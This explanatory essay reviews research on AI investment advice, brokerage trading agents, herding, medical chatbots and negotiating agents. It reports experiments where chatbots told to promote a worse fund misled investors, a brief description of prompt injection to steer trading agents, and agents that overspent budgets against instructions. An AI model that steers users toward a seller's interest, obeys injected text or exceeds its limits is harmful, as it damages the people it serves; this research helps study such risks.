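People seem about as willing to take investment advice from an AI as from a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a study by the OSC and the research company the Behavioural Insights Team, tested this with Canadians. Each participant received a suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool, then divided a hypothetical sum among shares, fixed income and cash. Participants followed the human's and the AI's suggestions about equally closely, and those of the human using AI most closely. They had no money at stake and may have accepted any reasonable suggestion, so the trial is better evidence of first impressions than of lasting trust.

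*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, by Cathy Yang, Kevin Bauer and colleagues, reports a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank. Some customers received advice from an AI alone, while others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice better or worse, but customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and they earned more as a result.

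The researchers conclude that a person's involvement made the advice more appealing. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers did not think the banker had made it more accurate. The banker's involvement helped customers because the advice was good, but it would make bad advice more dangerous. A bank could provide the same reassurance cheaply by having an employee sign off on whatever its software recommends.

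In a 2025 experiment by Merkle, however, people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations than a financial professional's, according to a review by Greubel and colleagues. The experiments comparing human and AI advice used different models, customers and stakes, so they don't establish a fixed ranking of the two. None of them suggests that people distrust AI advice enough to ignore it.

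People can also follow advice without understanding it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let randomly chosen participants talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The assistant generally told them to spend less. The conversation changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of economic concepts. People who follow good advice without learning why it is good will find it hard to recognise bad advice later.

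### When the chatbot works for the seller

Greubel and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has a product to sell. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. One provider charged more for each purchase and the other took a larger cut at the end. In simplified form, each regular payment grows to

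Final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

where x is the payment, β is the fee for each purchase and α is the share of the fund that the provider keeps at the end. The growth of the index is the same for both funds, so one provider pays more whatever the market does. Which one depends on the size of the payment.

Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and takes 4% at the end, while provider B charges $4 and takes 1%. Ignoring growth, a $50 payment leaves 49 × 0.96, or $47.04, with A and 46 × 0.99, or $45.54, with B. A $200 payment leaves $191.04 with A and $194.04 with B. The two are equal at $100. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the payments, not on taste or luck, but few people would see it at a glance.

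*When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,700 participants. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini advised some of them, and the researchers instructed it to promote a randomly chosen provider.

| Advice | Share choosing the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Chatbot that promotes the better fund | about 87% |
| Chatbot that promotes the worse fund | 34% |

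If half of all chatbots promoted the better fund and half the worse one, about 61% of people would choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice.

In another version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus when the investor picked the promoted fund. The disclosure made no measurable difference, perhaps because it warned people of a conflict of interest without helping them work out which fund was better.

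Greubel and colleagues also paid human participants a commission to promote one of the funds. These lay advisers swayed people toward the promoted fund, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot cut the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than the human advisers when the promoted fund was the worse one, and raised it by 9.9 points more when the fund was the better one. Advisers who said they worked in finance came closer to the chatbot but did not match it. Humans and the chatbot exchanged similar numbers of messages and made similar arguments, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, rate how persuasive each conversation was. It gave the chatbot's advice higher scores, and these ratings accounted for much of the gap. The ratings are weak evidence, since a model may favor its own text.

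Unlike the participants, real investors can ask a second chatbot or look up both funds' fees. But many will not, and the losses build up slowly. If an index returns 5% a year for 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $420,000 in a fund that charges 0.1% a year, and to about $364,000 in one that charges 0.6%.

Chatbots can also influence what people buy outside investing. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Greubel and colleagues, persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. Wu and colleagues found that commercial incentives in a model's instructions can make it favour expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

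Mezzi's experience suggests that such instructions would work outside the laboratory. When the company rewrote its system prompt, customers' purchases changed within weeks, although customers could not see the new instructions. Mezzi's change favoured cheap index funds because the model already favoured them. A bank could use the same method to promote its own funds, and it might already have many users. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million people by August 2025, although it uses prepared answers and not generative AI.

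A provider's interests can also influence the advice through the text that models learn from. Gupta thinks the preference for index funds may come from Reddit, where followers of John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, have a large forum. Vanguard's VTI received 54% of the assistant's recommendations in Baldinger's data, although it holds only about 16% of the assets in its category. 中金在线's *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, quotes Choukhmane's concern that companies may try to put their own material into future training data. In the same article, Baldinger warns that a change of model or provider could make the advice worse for investors. A company that replaced VTI in the models' answers would reach millions of savers without showing them an advertisement.

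## AI agents that place trades

An AI assistant leaves users to place trades themselves, and they often don't. Mezzi's customers were probably more willing than most to follow advice, but they acted on only 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. An AI agent can place the order itself, so it could turn good advice into better portfolios, as automatic robo-advisers have done, or carry out poor ideas that people would otherwise have dropped.

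Brokers opened their platforms to agents only in 2026, so researchers have not had time to compare customers' results before and after. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the models.

### How Robinhood's agents work

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect agents they already used, such as Claude Code or Codex, to a brokerage account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. At first agents could trade only shares, and they could do so without the customer approving each order, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Robinhood added options soon after and said in July that cryptocurrencies were next.

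The agents that Robinhood announced on 29 September work inside its own app and need no linking. A trade goes through these steps:

1. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and moves money in. The agent can spend only what is in that account.
2. The customer chooses a model. In a demonstration that Roberts saw, the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.
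3. The customer types an instruction in plain English, such as an order for $200 of Ford shares or a whole strategy, and can limit how much the agent trades at a time.
4. The model uses Robinhood's software tools to look up market data and the customer's portfolio, and then drafts an order.
5. The customer approves or rejects the order. This setting is on by default, but customers can switch it off at any time, and the agent then trades without asking.

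Robinhood also plans to offer Loops, which are standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. One Loop might check the market every morning and buy if certain conditions hold, and another might look for trades overnight.

Customers can also subscribe to data services, which Robinhood calls Agent Apps, for between $5 and $30 a month after a free trial. Robinhood's announcement lists one that tracks share trades by members of Congress, one that looks for unusual options activity, and one that detects "viral" shares from social media chatter.

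More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts by the end of September, about 0.5% of the company's 29 million customers. A month later these accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's results call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That averages less than $1,700 per account, compared with about $14,000 for Robinhood's customers overall. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said that use was growing faster, but he gave no figures for customers' returns in his prepared remarks.

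Early users seem to be trying agents with a small part of their money, so even large losses in these accounts would do limited damage to most of them. They are also self-selected, and most were comfortable connecting an AI model to a brokerage. If Robinhood publishes their results, these may be a poor guide to how the millions who can now set up an agent in the app will do.

Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure counts uses of its tools, including price lookups. That is about 200 uses per account per day, which shows how often agents check the market but not how often they trade.

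### What rivals offer

Public, another American broker, began introducing its own agents on 31 March, two months before Robinhood. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, followed on 11 June, and the finance company SoFi launched a product called Composer later that month, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). eToro lets customers connect outside agents, and the exchange Kraken says agents will be central to the next version of its app.

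Unlike the others, SoFi's Composer carries out fixed rules that the customer has reviewed and tested on past prices. Robinhood's agents can make a new decision each time they run, so Finder considers Composer's approach more predictable. A robo-adviser also follows fixed rules, but its rules come from portfolio theory, whereas Composer's customers can choose a rule because it would have made money in the past. If someone tests 200 worthless rules and each has a 5% chance of looking impressive, about ten will look impressive by chance.

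### Who bears the losses

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears all the risk of an agent's trades and of what happens to personal data once it reaches the AI company. Robinhood describes connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood also warns of "significant risk, including the possible loss of your entire investment".

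Robinhood argues that hosting agents is not giving financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend. This matters because American brokers must put a customer's interest first when they recommend a trade. The argument is stronger for an agent the customer brings from outside than for the agents in Robinhood's own app, because Robinhood selects the models on offer there, supplies the data and sells the subscriptions. Roberts calls legal liability unclear.

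Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC on 23 June about AI agents that place trades. Their letter (Foster and Sherman, 2026) contains 13 questions, including whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive technology, and requested answers by 31 July. On 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply.

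SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use, according to RegCompliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*. By that standard, a broker would seem to be responsible for an agent built into its app. The standard is harder to apply to an agent that a customer has connected, because the broker could say that the customer deployed it.

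FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what a user intended, leak sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to trace. Under existing rules, it recommends that firms limit what agents can do, record their actions and decide where a person should be involved. FINRA has asked firms for comments on agents but had not changed its rules when InvestmentNews published *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, describes the regulators' position as technology-neutral, meaning that a firm has the same obligations whether a person or a model does the work.

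### What models buy when asked to pick shares

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage hypothetical household portfolios. They worded the requests as an ordinary investor might and collected answers daily as the market moved. The daily collection matters because a model tested on past prices may have been trained on text describing what happened next.

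The models recommended about 20 holdings, mostly large technology companies whose shares had been rising. ThinkAdvisor reports that one version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia throughout the study. If Nvidia's price had halved while everything else stayed the same, the portfolio would have lost 9% to 10% of its value. The portfolios also became more concentrated over time.

Media attention explained most of the choices. The recommended companies had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. Some people also buy shares that have caught their attention, but a person only has time to look at a few companies, while a model can search thousands.

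The portfolios earned more than the S&P 500. To test whether this was skill, Carlin and colleagues used a method that Kent Daniel and others published in 1997. It compares each share with a group of shares of similar size, price relative to book value and recent returns. If a share gains 30% and its group gains 28%, the abnormal return is 2 percentage points, regardless of how the market did. By this measure, *AI Managed Household Portfolios* finds no statistically significant abnormal return, whether the models traded actively or bought once and held. The models had picked a kind of share that was doing well, and an investor could have got much the same result from a low-cost fund of large growth companies.

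However, the test was too short to detect modest skill. If a portfolio's return typically differs from its benchmark's by σ points a year, the standard error of its measured yearly advantage after T years is about σ ÷ √T. With a σ of 10 points and half a year of data, that is 14 points, so a model would have to beat its benchmark by about twice that, or 28 points a year, to be distinguishable from luck. Confirming a true advantage of 3 points a year would take more than 40 years. For the same reason, the early gain of the Claude-run portfolio that a copy-trading app sells is weak evidence of skill.

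### Why the same models recommend index funds to savers

Mezzi's assistant mostly suggested funds, and simulated savers who followed GPT-5.2 put only a few percent into single shares and similar assets. The most likely reason for the difference is what users asked for. Financial writers have explained how to save for retirement many times, and they usually recommend broad, cheap funds. That answer doesn't fit when someone asks which shares to buy, or how to beat the market, because a fund that holds the market can only match it.

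A model must choose among thousands of companies, mostly from text, and there is more text about companies in the news. When a share has risen, much of that text is also favourable, because journalists explain the rise by describing the company's successes. Carlin and colleagues' data support the link with news coverage, but the rest of this explanation is an inference.

People who open an account for a trading agent are more likely to ask for trades than for a retirement plan. The subscriptions may add to the problem, because a customer who pays $8 a month for a service that detects viral shares gives the model more information about what other people are already talking about. A good model could use this information to avoid those shares, but the customer probably didn't subscribe for that reason.

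### Forecasts that turn straight into trades

Investors often don't act on their beliefs because they forget, put it off or dislike paying to trade. This protects them from some of their own bad forecasts. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a small market with only AI models as traders to test whether the models also often fail to act on their beliefs.

Each of 20 agents started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest in each of 20 rounds, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. A share was therefore worth

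0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 units

because 14 units of cash would earn the same 0.7 in interest. At a price of 20, the average dividend would be only 3.5%, and cash would be the better choice unless the price went on rising. In every round the agents wrote down their plans, forecast the price and placed orders. The researchers ran markets with 14 leading models.

The agents showed the disposition effect, selling winners and keeping losers. Their forecasts put too much weight on recent price changes. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up these habits from text that people wrote. A robo-adviser's fixed rules weaken the disposition effect, but an agent built on a language model may not have this advantage.

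The agents' trades also followed their forecasts much more closely than people's trades do. In the robo-adviser example, a client who expects shares to beat cash by 5% a year should hold 65% of savings in shares, and one who expects 7% should hold 91%. Few people would move a quarter of their savings because a good year had raised their forecast by two percentage points. An agent might, and that would be a mistake if recent gains were the only reason for the higher forecast.

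Instructions considerably changed the size of price bubbles, which shrank when prompts told the agents to avoid particular biases and grew when prompts encouraged those biases. A retail customer who describes a strategy to an agent is writing this kind of prompt, so an instruction to buy whatever is rising will probably strengthen a tendency the model already has.

### Advice that changes with an irrelevant picture

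Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a different weakness. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 three times out of four, and a bad one once out of four. The models did not know which kind they had, but could work it out from the payments.

If q is the probability that the stock is good, its average payment is

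5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 dollars

so the stock beats the bond only when q is above 80%. Starting from even odds, one gain raises q to 75%, which is not enough. Two gains in a row raise it to 90%, and the stock is then worth $4 on average.

Before each choice, the models saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what the picture brought to mind. Although the instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment, the models chose the stock about 17 percentage points more often after a positive picture than after a negative one. The probabilities they gave afterwards hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The models would have earned more by choosing according to those probabilities.

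Training had a similar effect. Zheng gave one copy of GPT-4o mini extra training on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones. The first copy then chose the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%, though the reviews contained no information about investing.

These results are compatible with the close link Ouyang and Sui found between forecasts and trades. Zheng's models also chose the stock more often when they thought it was good, but the pictures affected their choices too. Agents in the simulated market saw no irrelevant pictures. An agent that reads the news, social media posts and a long chat with its owner will see plenty of irrelevant material.

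The GPT-5 models were less easily swayed than the older ones. Robinhood's customers can choose GPT-6, which Zheng did not test, so the effect on them is probably smaller than 17 points.

### Bubbles in markets of models

A small bias matters more if many agents share it, because their orders then push prices in the same direction. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and their forecasts determined the price:

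Price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. The asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3) ÷ 1.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so a forecast far above the asset's value turns out to be nearly right. Human volunteers in an earlier version of this experiment often produced bubbles.

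Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. When all six agents used the same model, the results ranged from stable prices near 60 to bubbles like those of the human volunteers. The most capable models generally kept the price near 60. When agents used different models, the same set-up could produce stable prices in one run and repeated bubbles in another, sometimes when only a minority of the agents used models that had formed bubbles in single-model markets.

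The advanced models did not reliably steady these mixed markets. When others followed the trend, the advanced models began to follow it too, because that was how to forecast well. They earned more than the simpler models but could make prices swing further.

Real share prices also respond to profits, takeovers and large funds that buy when prices are low, none of which exist in these experiments. Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $250 million, so agents could hardly move a large company's share price, though they might move a small company's.

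### Do chatbot users already trade alike?

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked for herding in real prices by studying 21 complete ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, it compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Researchers had earlier used Robinhood outages in the same way.

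While ChatGPT was down, retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, so some investors were evidently using it to trade. Signs of disagreement between investors increased. Stocks moved together less, and the proportion of price movement explained by one common factor across the market fell from 17.0% to 11.4%. Volatility fell by 9%, and its market-wide component fell by 27.5%. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns separate small errors into a shared one.

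He found signs that selling pressure while ChatGPT was available pushed prices too low and that prices later recovered, whereas trades based on good information should move prices permanently. The effect was weaker for companies with more recent news, perhaps because the chatbot had more varied material to work with.

The volatility figures are hard to accept in full. A 5.6% drop in retail trading seems too small to remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. Market-wide volatility is also the same for every share at a given moment, so the study's 1.56 million observations provide only 21 outages' worth of evidence for this result. Professional traders use ChatGPT too, and their absence during the outages could explain part of the drop in volatility. The author acknowledges having no record of what people asked ChatGPT or of individual accounts, so the study cannot link an investor's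 question to a trade.

The evidence for some herding is still stronger than these objections suggest, because trading volume, disagreement and common price movements all changed as the theory predicts. Other research that He cites has found that chatbots make individual investors' trades better informed. Chatbots can have both effects if they correct many individual mistakes but add one that their users share. Agents could increase herding because they can trade without waiting for a person to read the answer and place an order. Robinhood has made GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026, which gives many customers a reason to choose the same model.

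### What an agent changes for its owner

Agents bring back a cost that commission-free trading had removed. A subscription is a fixed charge, so it takes a larger share of a small account:

| Money in the agent's account | One $10 app, yearly cost | One $30 app, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,700, about the current average | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| $5,000 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| $14,000 | 0.9% | 2.6% |

A round trip on Robinhood costs 0.31%, so a customer would have to replace the whole portfolio 23 times a year to lose 7.1% to trading costs. Robinhood also plans to charge for using the models. Its executives say that most transactions will cost a negligible amount, but this may not be true of Loops. A Loop that costs 20 cents a run and runs on all 252 trading days would cost about $50 a year, or 3% of the average account.

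Placing a trade also takes less effort than ever. Workers in two American retirement plans traded more after they could use a website instead of the phone, though trading online was no cheaper. With a Loop and approval switched off, the owner doesn't have to do anything, and the agent will keep trading through the evenings and weekends when a person would have lost interest. The same convenience could help someone follow a good plan, such as buying an index fund every month, but brokers' recurring orders already do this without a model.

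Prompts to trade can now influence the agent as well as the customer. A customer who hands over a strategy may look at the app less and so see less of its lists of the day's biggest movers, though Robinhood notifies customers of every trade an agent makes, which may draw them back. But the agent reads market data and perhaps social media, and anyone who can influence that text can influence its trades. Foster and Sherman warn in their letter of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message so that a model will follow them. Someone who owns a small company's shares could try this to make agents buy them.

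How agents affect their users' confidence is the least certain part, because researchers have not yet measured it. Robinhood's advertising, which promises the power of hedge funds, could encourage an illusion of knowledge. An agent's fluent explanation of each trade could do the same, as a longer case history did for Oskamp's clinicians. People may also learn less from losses if they can blame the model. In a 2016 study, Tom Chang, David Solomon and Mark Westerfield found that investors tend to keep losing shares but readily sell losing funds, and suggested that this is because they can blame the fund's manager. Agent users might likewise replace a losing model with whichever has done best lately, repeating the mistake of people who copy top-ranked traders.

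Delegation has the best record of the five, but mainly where the new decision-maker followed sound rules. Vanguard's robo-adviser, for example, moved people into cheap index funds. A trading agent follows a strategy its owner chose and makes its own choices within it. If the owner's strategy is bad, the agent will probably carry it out more consistently than the owner would.

Requiring approval for each order by default gives people a chance to stop a mistake, and many will keep the setting because people tend to stick with defaults. But approval may not protect them for long. Someone who receives ten proposals a day will probably stop reading them, and a person who can't judge a share without help can't easily judge an agent's case for it either. Limits on the size of the account and of each trade are likely to do more good because they don't depend on the owner's attention.

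### Better models, and what happens when everyone has them

These experiments all used models older than GPT-6, so their results may soon be out of date. The newer models Zheng tested were less swayed by pictures, and the most capable models Saxena and colleagues tested kept prices near their true value when they traded only with each other. A more capable agent might identify overpriced popular shares, rebalance when needed and avoid trading on viral posts, which most retail investors have failed to do for themselves.

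Some of these gains would last even if everyone had the same agent, because one person's diversification, lower fees or smaller tax bill doesn't make the same gains less useful to others. In Taiwan, individual investors lost 3.8 percentage points a year by trading, mostly to commissions, taxes and orders placed at bad prices. Agents that traded less, and more patiently, could save much of that for millions of people at once.

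An advantage in picking shares shrinks as more people use it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a share trading at $10.00 is worth $10.20, and that every $100,000 of purchases raises the price by one cent. If agents spend $200 each, the first 10,000 of them push the price up to $10.20 and pay $10.10 on average, for a gain of about 1%. If 20,000 agents buy, the price reaches $10.40. They pay $10.20 on average, so as a group they gain nothing, and the second 10,000 lose money even though the model's estimate was correct.

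Professional firms can use the same models with faster data and lower costs, and are likely to be among the first buyers. By Sharpe's arithmetic, retail investors as a group can beat the market only if other investors trail it, so their agents would have to be better than those of the firms they trade against. A subscription that any Robinhood customer can buy for $10 a month is unlikely to give them that advantage.

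Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, argues that people who rely on similar models will apply sound methods without knowing when those methods stop working, and so will make the same mistakes together. He expects professionals to profit, since independent fund managers could buy what the crowd has oversold. This is a forecast written for professional investors, and it assumes that the models stay alike. Customers who choose different models and give them different instructions would herd less, although the mixed markets in Saxena and colleagues' experiment show that variety doesn't guarantee stability.

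A better model could help many customers most by advising them not to trade. It is less likely to give that advice when a customer asks for daily trades, and neither the broker nor the sellers of data have much reason to encourage it. A customer who buys and holds has no use for a Loop and generates almost no payment for order flow for Robinhood.

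## AI aids for nonexperts outside investing

People without expert knowledge also ask AI models how to run a small business or whether a headache needs a doctor, and some have let agents bargain for them. Several researchers have randomly assigned who gets this help, so selection effects affect their results less than they affect most of the evidence on investors. But two important experiments on advice used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old.

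### A business adviser in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food outlets and poultry farms. About half, chosen at random, received a WhatsApp assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The others received a guide to running a small business. The guide worked as a placebo, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing what they had changed. The researchers asked the owners about sales and profits four times over two months.

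The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on business performance. The assistant caused businesses that had been performing below the median to do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have gained over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger because profits vary more among successful businesses.

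Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. A model the researchers trained to identify an owner's group from their messages was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The two groups differed in which advice they used. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners more often cut prices or advertised. About 51% of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned doing so, compared with about 39% of those without it.

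A price cut can easily reduce a shop's profit. If a shop buys a product for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, cutting the price to 90 halves the profit on each sale, so the shop must sell twice as many to make the same total profit.

Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker owners were worse at judging which suggestions would help. They reached this explanation by exploring the owners' texts after seeing the results. Another possible explanation is that owners who are short of money may choose discounts because they cost nothing up front. Under either explanation, the owners had to do the hardest step themselves, which was choosing which suggestions to follow. They received about 24 suggestions on average, and a newer model that still offered a long list could have the same effect.

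Easier access to AI also seems to change who goes into business. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that generative AI led many more people to start businesses alone, but the number of high-quality ventures did not rise proportionally. Similarly, eToro drew in less experienced investors with smaller accounts when it ended commissions.

### Judging symptoms with a chatbot

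Medical questions have better-defined answers than a shopkeeper's questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 British adults on everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

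When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right response 56% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right response in at most about 44%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition.

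The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost:

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Names one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss came from what people told the chatbot. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

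Participants lost the rest when they chose among the chatbots' answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

None of the participants was ill, and each received £2.25. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic, so the study is better evidence of where conversations fail than of how often patients are harmed.

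### What newer models have changed

Models now answer medical questions better. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. But a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. In some cases, Bean and colleagues found that a model scored above 80% on exam questions while people using it had success rates below 20%.

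It matters more whether a model asks for the facts that a patient leaves out. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

Models have improved at gathering clinical information but are still uneven. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. Scores ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models generally did better. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors and AI models interviewed the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of cases correctly, compared with 27% for the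 models, and needed 40% fewer turns.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in early tests, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised people in more than half of emergencies to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendations also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. The chatbot in Damm and colleagues' investment experiment similarly tended to confirm what participants already believed.

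A retest suggests that the test method accounted for much of the headline error rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that this rate is based on 33 wrong answers out of 64, all to variants of four scenarios about asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The original test also made the model choose from a fixed list of answers. Newer models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when they received messages like those a patient would write.

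These tests use scripted messages or simulated patients, which are a poor substitute for the public. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, the model identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that ended in July 2025, compared AI with internet searches among 6,360 participants. Its results should be a better guide to whether people now benefit more from chatbots.

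AI systems that lead the patient interview look promising. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately after using a purpose-built AI symptom-assessment service. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors monitored every conversation and did not need to end any for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected the chatbot or added information in up to six. That study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company.

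### Agents that buy and negotiate

When an agent completes a purchase, the user does not have to choose among suggestions, so the result depends more on the model and its initial instructions.

Anthropic tested the effect of the model on 69 of its own employees in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without consulting them again. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

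The company also ran three further versions of the market for research. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The average employee made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases in the real market, so at that rate the weaker model would cost

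2.7 × $2.68 + 2.7 × $2.45 = about $14

or 14% of the budget. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means a fair deal, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers believe the better one is worth paying for, but it assigned the models at random, and the differences in deal prices are large.

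*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller disadvantage for buyers. Nine models bargained with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Buyers with a weak model paid about 2% more when the seller had a strong one, or $600 on a $30,000 car. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 points when the seller had the weakest model, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer had the weakest model. Shops are likely to have better agents than their customers, so this imbalance would usually work against consumers.

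Some agents in the same experiment also spent more than the buyer's budget, against their instructions. Others were told to get the lowest possible price but settled sooner when the buyer had more money, and so got a worse deal. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may follow a budget more reliably.

The user's instructions can matter as much as the model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Much of the variation depended on who had written the instructions. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency". According to notes on a talk about the experiment, also titled *Agentic Interactions* (2025), participants were buying or selling cars, and poor instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while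 good ones were much richer.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Perhaps tone matters less than information. Claude had also interviewed every participant and turned the answers into instructions, so people who write poor prompts were at less of a disadvantage. GPT-5.2's financial advice varied with who wrote the prompt, and an interview might narrow those gaps too.

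### When a poor question still gets a good answer

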